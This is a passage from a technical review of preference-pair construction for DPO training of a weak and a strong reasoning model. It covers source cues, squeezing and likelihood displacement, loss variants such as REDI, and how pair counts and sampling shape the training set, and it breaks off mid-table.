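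### Where the size rule fails

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains from the size rule. They started from the preference data for a small OLMo 2 model, in which many models wrote the answers and an AI judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. They then trained seven models on both kinds of data. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points.

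| Trained model | Many sources and a judge | Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | Mean of five fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 |

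The five pairs came from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Curci and colleagues tested 27 combinations of a trained model and a fixed pair, and the judged data did better in 25 of them. Many of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent.

Their explanation is the source cue, and they calculate how much a single feature can give away. Suppose that a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

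$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the shares are 90% and 20%, the accuracy is 85%. More data from the same two models will not reduce this accuracy. A cue can also be stronger within a subject than it is overall. If one model uses bold text mainly in mathematics and the other mainly in programming, the overall shares may be equal, but the trained model can still use the cue within each subject.

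The data contained such cues. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote an answer. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, for two fixed pairs of models. On a measure of separation where chance is 50%, it scored 83% for one pair and 100% for the other. During DPO, models also ranked far more of the training pairs correctly when the pairs came from fixed sources, even though they gained less on the benchmarks.

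If source cues are the problem, adding sources should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, grouped the models into three tiers by benchmark score, and always marked the answer from the higher tier as preferred. The four models they trained this way gained 1.0 points on average, compared with 0.4 with fixed pairs and 2.5 with judged data. Variety of sources accounts for a little over a quarter of the difference between fixed pairs and judged data. Most of the rest may come from the judge, which can reject a strong model's bad answer.

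Training settings may also explain part of the failure. A learning rate that worked well for the judged data often damaged models trained on fixed pairs, so Curci and colleagues also tried lower rates for the fixed pairs. Lower rates change a model less, which limits both the damage and the possible gain.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues. For OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the size rule matched judged data, but for the smaller OLMo2-1B-SFT it gained nothing, while judged data added nearly five points. AlpacaEval 2 cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the average gain from the best pair for Tülu-3-8B-SFT was still over four points without it. The source models also differed, since Geng and colleagues took their pairs from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, neither of which Curci and colleagues used for their fixed pairs. Some pairs of source models may have a better ratio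 of useful differences to stylistic ones, but nobody has yet tested this by training the same models on both sets of pairs.

### What this means for checked pairs

The size rule would have failed for the two ThinkLogit models because the smaller one was more accurate on the training problems. A strength rule would have to rank them by measured accuracy instead, which means choosing the small model's answers. That would still mislabel 22% of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and checking against an answer key easily removes those errors.

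Checking answers also discards most of the pairs. Five completions from each model on 5,772 problems give 144,300 possible pairs with one completion from each model, but only 38% of them contain exactly one correct answer. In the rest, both answers are correct or both are wrong, and the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that some of these pairs could still teach the model about reasoning. Using them would require another way to decide which answer is better, such as a judge that reads the steps.

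Correct labels do not remove the source cue, but checking answers against a key makes it possible to weaken the cue by mixing Type-1 and Type-2 pairs, since either model's answer can be the preferred one. A fixed strength rule does not allow this mixing because it always selects the same model's answer.

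## Training on answers the weak model would not write itself

Every Type-1 or Type-2 pair contains one completion that the weak model wrote and one that it probably would not have written. DPO raises the probability of the unfamiliar completion in a Type-1 pair and lowers it in a Type-2 pair. Either update can go wrong even when the labels are correct.

### The first training step

Before training, every pair has a weight of one half, so the first step depends only on the average gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. For text that the weak model wrote, these averages simplify. Let $C$ be the probability that the weak model solves a given problem and $W = 1 - C$ the probability that it fails. Its incorrect completions turn up in proportion to their own probabilities, so the average gradient over them is

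$$\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{W}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla W}{W} = \nabla\log W.$$

So, on average, pushing down the weak model's own mistakes lowers its total probability of failing. By the same argument, pushing up its own correct completions raises $\log C$. This simplification doesn't apply to the strong model's text, so training on that text just makes the weak model imitate it or move away from it.

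| Pairing | Effect of the chosen completions | Effect of the rejected completions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak single-source | Raise the weak model's chance of success | Lower its chance of failure |
| Type-1 | Imitate the strong model's correct text | Lower the weak model's chance of failure |
| Type-2 | Raise the weak model's chance of success | Move away from the strong model's incorrect text |

This holds only on average over many completions, and only while the weak model is still close to the version that wrote them.

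Pan and colleagues prove a related result for DPO when the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are sampled afresh from the model during training, regardless of quality. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so for small $\beta$ the rejected answers' contribution cancels out and DPO is close to SFT on the chosen answers. In their test on a public chat dataset, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. On grade-school mathematics, the two were within 0.2 points.

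Type-1 pairs are close to this arrangement, so training on them should have some of the same effects as SFT on the strong model's answers. SFT on those answers damaged the ThinkLogit guide more than any other training, and training on Type-1 pairs alone did the second most damage.

### Pushing down text that is already improbable

Type-2 pairs have a different problem. A model picks each token from a set of scores, and lowering one token's log-probability changes all the scores at that position. A step of size $\eta$ against token $r$ lowers the score of $r$ by $\eta(1-p_r)$ and raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta p_i$, where $p$ is the probability before the step. The score of the most probable of the other tokens rises the most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ for an invented position with four possible tokens.

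| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| B | 15.0% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Pushing down A, which the model often writes, shifts probability to the alternatives. Pushing down D lowers D's probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and raises that of A, whether or not A is right. The step against D also widens the DPO margin 23 times as much as the step against A, because the margin depends on ratios of probabilities. Training can therefore reduce the loss quickly while barely changing what the model writes.

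Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in a simple classifier. They then looked for it in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs written by other models or people. The chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less probable. Only the model's most probable continuation rose, from an average log-probability of −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This rise was faster than the one SFT produced for its training answers.

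ThinkLogit-DPO makes only one pass rather than eight, and at a low learning rate, so squeezing may have had little time to build up. It also matters which parts of the strong model's text are improbable. A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few surprising tokens are enough to make the whole text very unlikely. The weak model would rarely open a solution with the strong model's bold headings, but once a heading is there, it may assign fairly high probability to the algebra that follows, since both models belong to the Qwen family. Lowering the probability of a mistake in that algebra could still help a guide. Anyone with the two models could check this with little compute by calculating the weak model's log-probability for each token of the strong model's solutions.

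Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected text is more familiar to it. With ChatGPT as judge, responses from a model trained this way were preferred to those of a normally trained one 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The remedy looks unattractive for Type-2 pairs, because it would mean fine-tuning the weak model on the strong model's short, incorrect solutions.

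*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the gradient that pushes down a rejected response once that response's probability is very low. This may leave a smaller margin than plain DPO, but that doesn't matter if the extra margin came from suppressing text the model would not write anyway.

### When both completions become less probable

DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen answer, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other text, and they call the displacement benign if that text is as good as the chosen answer and catastrophic if it is much worse. In mathematics, the probability might go to another correct solution or to a wrong one.

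In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word by two numbers: "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). A word's score is the inner product of its numbers with the model's internal state. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1). That direction has an inner product of 0.5 with "Yes", −0.5 with "No" and −1.75 with "Never". The table shows two steps of size 2.

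| | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 85.0% | 53.4% | 13.5% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| "Yes" (in neither answer) | 10.0% | 46.4% | 86.5% |
| Log-ratio of "No" to "Never" | 2.8 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

The log-ratio grows by 2.5 at every step, so the loss keeps falling. Because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part and leaves a difference that points slightly towards "Yes".

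The same thing happened at full scale when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals of unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the fall and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected responses became much less probable on test data too.

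To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues use a score based on the model's internal states. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these states over all the tokens of the chosen completion, and $H_r$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score means a greater risk of displacement. At first sight, mixed pairs should be fairly safe, because the two models write so differently, and weak single-source pairs should be the risky ones.

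The sums grow with length, however, which matters for the two ThinkLogit models because the weak model's solutions are about six times as long as the strong model's. Suppose that the average state has the same size in both texts, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The score is then proportional to $c L_r - L_c$, where $L_c$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected solutions. For a typical Type-2 pair, with the long solution chosen, the score is always negative. For a typical Type-1 pair, with the short solution chosen, it is positive whenever $c$ exceeds 0.16, and the cosine for two solutions to the same problem could easily be that high.

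This is a rough estimate, but it is plausible because DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so a typical Type-1 pair pushes about six tokens down for each one it pushes up. If displacement harmed the ThinkLogit guides, it probably did the most damage to the one trained only on Type-1 pairs.

### Protecting the chosen answer

The SFT term that Pang and colleagues add to the DPO loss guards against such a joint fall. For each pair, their loss is

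$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|},$$

where $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and $\alpha$ was 1 in their experiments. If the chosen answer becomes less probable, the second term grows, so the model can no longer lower the loss for free by letting both answers fall. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers beforehand was no substitute. It left DPO at 60.3% accuracy on grade-school word problems, compared with 73.1% with the added term, and the chosen answers then lost probability even faster.

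The pairs in that experiment were mostly the model's own text. *Harnessing Negative Signals* tests the opposite case, in which a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote both answers. Xu and colleagues found that DPO with a small $\beta$ reached the highest accuracy but could then collapse, with both answers rapidly losing probability. A larger $\beta$ kept training stable but capped the accuracy. Their method, REDI (reinforcement distillation), drops the reference model and the sigmoid and minimises

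$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{|y_r|}\right].$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the two completions count equally. If both lose one unit of log-probability per token, the loss does not change, so training does not discourage them from falling together. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value that worked best, the same fall raises the loss by 0.2. This let Xu and colleagues use a learning rate that had made training collapse with $\alpha = 1$.

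All the models in the table have 1.5 billion parameters, and the score is the average over five benchmarks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers, three passes | 41.9 |
| – then DPO | 47.2 |
| – then the symmetric loss ($\alpha=1$) | 47.7 |
| – then REDI ($\alpha=0.8$) | 48.3 |
| SFT on correct answers, five passes | 45.8 |
| – then REDI ($\alpha=0.8$) | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6 |

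The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' weak model. REDI slightly outperformed it with about a sixth as many examples, all of them public.

The incorrect answers contributed less than the first few rows suggest. Two more passes of SFT, which used no incorrect answers, account for 3.9 of the 5.3 points that DPO gained. REDI still added 3.7 points from the stronger starting point, where SFT had levelled off, and this is the better estimate of how much the second stage adds. REDI's 1.1-point lead over DPO is about two standard errors, which do not include variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint for each method and tuned on one of the five benchmarks.

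REDI has not been tested on pairs from two different models. Dividing by length would remove the six-to-one imbalance in Type-1 pairs, but each token of the strong model's short solution would then get about six times the weight of a token in the weak model's long one, which could strengthen the pull towards short answers.

### Whose answers teach more

Two 2024 papers argued, for different reasons, that a model learns best from its own text. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that sampling often from the current model gave clearly better results in a task where the best response was very short and the starting model rarely wrote short responses. It made little difference in a task where the best response had about the usual length. The paper also found that models learn faster with methods that lower the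 probability of bad responses than with methods that only raise the probability of good ones.

By this account, the weak ThinkLogit model needs fresh samples most on problems it almost never solves and has little need of them on problems it usually solves. But its own samples on the hardest problems contain no correct answers to learn from. Type-1 pairs can supply those answers, which is the best argument for including them.

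In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had the fine-tuned models write correct solutions to the same problems. Training on these self-written solutions worked as well as training on the large models' solutions to twice as many problems. Part of the benefit came from having several solutions per problem, but with only one per problem, the self-written solutions still had an advantage of more than one percentage point. They were also more probable under the original model than the large models' solutions were. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model tends to memorise text that is hard for it to fit, and so generalises less well from it.

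The researchers had less success with plain preference pairs, which the paper defines as a large model's reference solution paired with the student's own incorrect one. These are close to Type-1 pairs, and DPO on them did no better than SFT. DPO worked when the researchers located the mistake before building the pair. For each step of an incorrect solution, they sampled new endings to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. They then cut the solution off at the first step where that chance was lowest and used the shortened text as the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs matched SFT on eight times as much data.

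That result suggests that whole-solution pairs leave much of the useful information in an incorrect answer unused. In the weak model's failed attempt at the cubic polynomial, this method would not lower the probability of anything after the fatal step, whereas ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole attempt. The method needs many extra samples, since every step requires its own set of endings.

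Later work does not clearly favour either source. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than who wrote the rejected ones. Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the worst answers were always rejected. Changing the rejected answers while always choosing the best ones moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. In mathematics, neither change moved the score by more than two points, so the finding applies mainly to chat. Replacing a tenth of the data with pairs that included the model's own text raised scores by 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on grade-school mathematics, but the gains were smaller when the chosen answers were poor.

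*CroCo* makes the strongest case for training a model on its own text. Preference pairs written by a three-billion-parameter model helped that model in 11 of 14 settings, but pairs from the same source did little for a nine-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this difference to who wrote the text rather than to its quality. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because text good enough to improve a small model may not be good enough to improve a larger one.

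Sun and colleagues trained models for two rounds, using each possible order of on-policy and off-policy pairs. They suggest that other models' text helps more at first, when a model still lacks the preferred behaviour, and that the model's own text helps more later, when it needs only refinement. The weak ThinkLogit model had already learned to reason at length, so it seems to belong to the later stage.

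*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves, for an idealised model, that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if no pair contains it. The theorem is too pessimistic about real models, which generalise from one solution to similar ones, but it is still a reason to include some answers that the weak model would not write itself.

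But the answers can differ too much from what the weak model would write. Geng and colleagues found that training a much smaller model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to a 32-billion-parameter model's made it worse. Both answers in those pairs were unlike what the small model would write, whereas a mixed ThinkLogit pair has at least one answer that the weak model wrote.

The rejected answers may also have effects that do not show up in tests on familiar problems. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO gradient that makes chosen answers more likely from the part that makes rejected answers less likely. On tasks like those in training, the first part accounts for most of the change in the model. The second part shapes the model's behaviour on other tasks, and only later in training. If this holds for mathematics,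 one short pass over the pairs may end before the incorrect answers have had much effect.

### Correcting the weak model's own attempt

The strong model can also produce a more familiar chosen answer by repairing the weak model's attempt instead of solving the problem from scratch. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, a seven-billion-parameter model answers a problem. If the answer or its format is wrong, a much stronger model points out the errors and rewrites the solution. Once a rewrite has the right answer and format, it becomes the chosen answer, and the original attempt becomes the rejected one. The small model then trains on that pair, with optional SFT on the rewrite, and tries the problem again.

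The training set had only 700 basic arithmetic problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with two correctors. For the two competition scores, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts is right.

| Test | Before | Corrected by Nova Premier | Corrected by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 83.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| MATH500 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
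| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 40.7 | 53.3 | 40.7 |

The abstract reports the rises to 30.0 on AIME 2025 and 53.3 on the letter task together, but they came from two different trained models, and neither improved on everything. A mathematics model improved much more, from 6.0 to about 72 on MATH500, but mostly because its answers were better formatted. Before training, it had often failed to follow the test's instructions.

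The improvement on word problems looks real, but it does not show that correction is better than ordinary Type-1 pairs, because the experiments include no version in which the strong model solves the problems independently. Theory gives reasons for and against correction. A rewrite that keeps most of the original wording is easier for the weak model to learn and contains fewer clues about which model wrote it. But it is also very similar to the rejected answer, and Razin and colleagues expect displacement when the two answers are very similar.

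The correcting model must also be able to solve the problem. The strong ThinkLogit model was right less often than the weak one on the training problems, so it would be a poor corrector. For a guide, it might be more natural to have the weak model rewrite the strong model's failed attempts. This would produce a kind of Type-2 pair in which the two answers differ far less in style.

### Scoring the weak model's text token by token

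On-policy distillation avoids unfamiliar text entirely. The weak model writes a completion, and the strong model reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_L(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $\pi_L$ is the strong model and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. This is the KL divergence from the weak model to the strong one. A token that the weak model likes and the strong model finds very unlikely adds a large penalty at exactly that point. A 5,000-token solution therefore yields 5,000 separate scores, whereas a preference pair yields one label for two whole solutions.

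In this direction, the divergence is mode-seeking, so the weak model can do well by concentrating on a few kinds of answer that the strong model is likely to give, without covering everything the strong model might write. Tajwar and colleagues show that mode-seeking objectives move probability to good answers faster than SFT does, and they note that Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had already used such an objective for distillation. Self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, is a related approach. *CroCo* cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which self-distillation let models keep learning without forgetting earlier skills.

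The method needs several things that pairs do not:

- It needs the strong model's probabilities for text that the strong model did not write. Pairs need only finished answers, which any commercial service can provide.
- The two models must divide text into the same tokens, or someone has to translate between the two vocabularies.
- The strong model must be available throughout training, because the weak model keeps writing new text. Pairs can be collected once.
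- The strong model has to be worth copying, since the loss is lowest when the two models are identical.

On the other hand, it needs no answer key.

ThinkLogit already meets the first two conditions because its guidance adds the two models' token scores. The last condition rules out plain distillation from this strong model, which would teach the weak model to give up the long reasoning that makes it useful. If the weak model became a copy of the strong one, it would have no corrections to offer as a guide. Checked pairs avoid this because the answer key, not the strong model, determines which text training makes more likely.

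If the strong model reasons at length and is usually right, on-policy distillation would be a serious alternative to Type-1 pairs for training a weak model that will work alone. None of the experiments above trains the same model both ways. The closest evidence is the eightfold gain that Setlur and colleagues got from locating the faulty step, which suggests that finer-grained feedback on a model's own text can help a great deal. But their estimates came from checked final answers, and a strong model's token probabilities may be a less reliable guide to where a solution went wrong. For example, both ThinkLogit models failed the cubic polynomial problem, and the model that answered 55 may assign high probability to the step that led the other to 100.

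## How many pairs to make and how to sample them

Five completions from each model can give between 0 and 25 mixed pairs, depending on which are correct. Suppose each model writes $k$ completions for a problem, and $a$ of the weak model's and $b$ of the strong model's are correct. Pairing each of the weak model's $a$ correct completions with each of the strong model's $k-b$ incorrect ones gives $a(k-b)$ Type-2 pairs. Pairing the strong model's correct completions with the weak model's incorrect ones gives $b(k-a)$ Type-1 pairs. The table applies this to four invented problems with $k=5$.

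| Problem | Weak model correct ($a$) | Strong model correct ($b$) | Type-2 pairs | Type-1 pairs | Type-2 minus Type-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 | −15 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last column follows a simple rule, because the product $ab$ cancels in the subtraction:

$$a(k-b) - b(k-a) = k(a-b).$$

The surplus of one type over the other therefore depends only on how many more correct completions one model has. Summed over a training set, the surplus is $k$ times the difference between the two models' total numbers of correct completions, however those completions are spread across problems. Unless the two models are equally accurate, making every possible pair gives more pairs of one type than the other.

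Using every pair also weights each problem by the number of pairs it yields, $k(a+b)-2ab$. This number is largest when one model always succeeds and the other always fails. Problem A therefore counts five times as much as problem D, although each has ten completions.

The extra pairs add no new text. Every pair starts with the same weight in the DPO gradient, so at the start of training the 25 pairs from problem A give a total gradient in the same direction as five pairs that use each completion once, but five times as large. Using every possible pair therefore weights each of the weak model's correct solutions by the number of times the strong model failed. That seems sensible if the weak model will guide the strong one, because it should learn most where the strong model needs help. It is a poor choice if the weak model will work alone, because it already solves problem A every time.

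### The ThinkLogit-DPO training set

On the ThinkLogit training problems, the weak model had 6,239 more correct completions than the strong model, so the rule gives $5 \times 6{,}239 = 31{,}195$ more Type-2 than Type-1 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report 43,209 Type-2 and 11,974 Type-1 pairs, which is 31,235 more. The rule is exact, so the extra 40 must come from how they counted. This could happen if a problem appears twice in the data and pairs were formed across the two copies.

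The accuracy gap fixes the difference between the two counts, but their ratio also depends on how often the models succeed on the same problems. If every problem were equally hard for a given model, the same accuracies would give about 53,100 Type-2 and 22,000 Type-1 pairs, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The actual ratio is 3.6 to 1, because the two models tend to solve the same problems. This overlap removes about 10,000 pairs from each type, which is a fifth of the Type-2 pairs but nearly half of the Type-1 pairs.

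Some completions also appear far more often than others.

| Completions | Number | Average uses in the full pool | Average uses in 10,000 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, correct | 18,651 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| Strong model, incorrect | 16,448 | 2.6 | 0.48 |
| Strong model, correct | 12,412 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Weak model, incorrect | 10,209 | 1.2 | 0.21 |

The random draw of 10,000 training pairs should contain about 7,830 Type-2 and 2,170 Type-1 pairs, and it leaves out most of the completions. It also tends to omit problems on which the models nearly agree. For a problem like A, which has 25 pairs, the draw includes 4.5 on average and has less than a 1% chance of including none. A problem like D has only five pairs, so the draw includes 0.9 on average and omits the problem entirely 37% of the time.

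Training made one pass over the 10,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 313 steps. The learning rate rose to $5\times10^{-6}$ over the first tenth of the run, about 31 steps, and then declined. The constant $\beta$ was 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly trained on 10,000 pairs, the number they give in the main text and results table of the July 2025 version of their paper. In that version's appendix, they describe all 55,183 pairs as "used in DPO training", which would have taken about 1,725 steps, but in the published version's appendix they call the 55,183 a pool.

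Zhang and colleagues report no results for any other number of pairs, and they tested only three values of the mixing weight $\lambda$ (0, 1 and the natural share of Type-1 pairs, about 0.22). It would be easy to try a value of 0.5 and to repeat the random draw. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would multiply the weight of each Type-1 pair by 2.3 and that of each Type-2 pair by 0.64, which would also remove the reward for simply preferring the weak model's text. Two independent draws of 10,000 would share only about 18% of their pairs, so a second run would show how much the result depends on the particular pairs.

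### What more completions per problem would add

Doubling $k$ doubles the compute needed for sampling and quadruples the expected number of pairs. If the weak model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the strong model with probability $q$, the problem yields on average $k^2p(1-q)$ Type-2 pairs and $k^2q(1-p)$ Type-1 pairs. Every problem's expected count grows by the same factor, so a larger $k$ doesn't correct the uneven weight of different problems or the surplus of one type.

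A larger $k$ can yield pairs from problems that would otherwise supply none. If both models solve a problem 90% of the time, the chance that ten completions include at least one error is 65%. With 20 completions it is 88%, and with 60 it is 99.8%. Likewise, on problems that both models nearly always fail, more completions raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer.

Sampling more answers per problem also brings in false labels. Suppose that both models always solve a problem but the checker rejects one correct answer in ten. In the data, this problem looks like one that each model solves 90% of the time, and every pair from it has a correct answer on the rejected side. Real checking errors are less evenly spread, since a checker that mishandles one way of writing an answer will mishandle it every time. Still, the more often the models attempt an easy problem, the more likely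 a checking error is to turn it into training data.

These easy problems may not be worth the trouble. *Olmo 3* removed them before reinforcement learning, which followed DPO. It sampled eight answers to each problem and dropped any problem the model solved more than five times. When reinforcement learning started from the model before DPO, the results were about equally good whether that model or the DPO-trained one was used to filter the problems. The problems that only the DPO-trained model solved easily apparently added nothing. This evidence is indirect, because reinforcement learning uses problems differently from DPO.

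Extra completions might be more useful for improving the chosen answers. A correct final answer often comes with unsound reasoning, and a judge that reads the steps could pick the soundest of several solutions that reach the correct answer. If half of such solutions are unsound, and the faults occur independently, the chance of having at least one sound solution rises from 50% with one to 87.5% with three.

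### How many pairs are enough

More preference data usually helps, but not always. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024) trained models on increasing shares of a pool of preference datasets. Performance generally improved with more data, but it dipped at around 60% of the pool and varied considerably across three runs. The paper suggests that results depend heavily on which pairs a subset contains. A single run at each size could easily have been misleading about how much data is best.

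*Olmo 3* tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate, making one pass over the data each time. The best number differed from task to task, and training past it lowered the score. The reasoning version used 200,000 pairs, one per prompt, of which about 19,400 were mathematical. ThinkLogit-DPO has a twentieth as many pairs, with an average of 1.7 per problem.

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences*, report results at a much smaller scale. Their method, CoWest, trains a weak model on pairs of its own drafts, labelled by whether each draft helped a strong model. Performance was still improving at 2,000 pairs on medical exam questions and on judging the safety of conversations, but it peaked at 1,000 on questions about hypothetical situations.

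Jiao and colleagues attribute the early peak to repetition. The dataset of hypothetical questions contains only about 2,000 examples, so making more pairs meant sampling repeatedly from the same examples. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding new questions. If repetition is the cause, the ThinkLogit pool has a similar risk because it uses each correct weak completion 2.3 times on average. The random draw of 10,000 pairs largely avoids that risk.

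Lee and colleagues tested whether a small number of well-chosen pairs could replace a large set. They started with 16,500 pairs in which the chosen solution came from s1-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller s1-3B. For each of the five aspects of reasoning their judge rated, they kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in ratings and trained Nemotron-8B on them.

With 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 points on harder mathematics and 0.8 points on science. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on harder mathematics was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Step coherence, which measures how well each step follows from the one before, was the most consistently useful aspect.

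These results show that a few thousand pairs can be enough, but they don't show that the selection helped. Lee and colleagues report no results for random subsets of the same sizes, and 5,000 random pairs might have done just as well. The ranking of the five aspects is also uncertain, because some of them select nearly the same data. The top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and the top 1,000 for strategy coherence (whether the overall plan makes sense) had 87% of their pairs in common, so any difference in results between the two sets comes from the other 13% or from chance.

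Selecting pairs also takes compute. The judge rated each solution five times, so rating 16,500 pairs took 165,000 judgements. That may use more compute than it saves when a training run takes only four hours, as it does for ThinkLogit-DPO.

Most of these experiments did not separate the effect of the number of pairs from that of the amount of training. In a single pass, twice as many pairs means twice as many steps. The *Olmo 3* scores fell once the number of pairs passed a certain point, but too many updates may have caused this rather than too many pairs, since DPO can keep lowering the probability of both completions as training goes on. Lee and colleagues instead trained until the loss levelled off and kept the best checkpoint just before that, so a smaller set may have had more passes. A cleaner test would fix the number of steps and vary only the number of distinct pairs.

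For ThinkLogit-DPO, 10,000 pairs is a reasonable number but probably not a carefully optimised one. Lee and colleagues' results suggest also trying 2,000 to 5,000, although they used a learning rate a hundred times lower and trained a larger model. Using many more than 10,000 could increase sycophancy, which Blank and colleagues found rose far more after training on 75,000 pairs than on 10,000.

### Which rejected completion to take

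When a reward model scores the completions, a common rule is to choose the highest-scoring one and reject the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this rule stops working as the number of completions grows. They had four chat models answer each prompt between 5 and 200 times and trained each model on its own best and worst responses. The models did not improve steadily with more samples, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

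To find out why, Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses to each prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses give 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained all four models on each. The best results came from pairing a chosen response at or near the top with a rejected one about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than with the very worst.

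Llama-3-8B-Instruct then had a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than with the best-over-worst rule. Its win rate was only 34.6% when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, with the rejected response one standard deviation above the mean and the chosen response two. The best-over-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss the paper compares but did not produce the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

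They recommend pairing the best of all the responses, as the chosen answer, with the worst of five random ones, as the rejected answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first row comes from earlier work by other researchers.

| Rule | Responses per prompt | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate |
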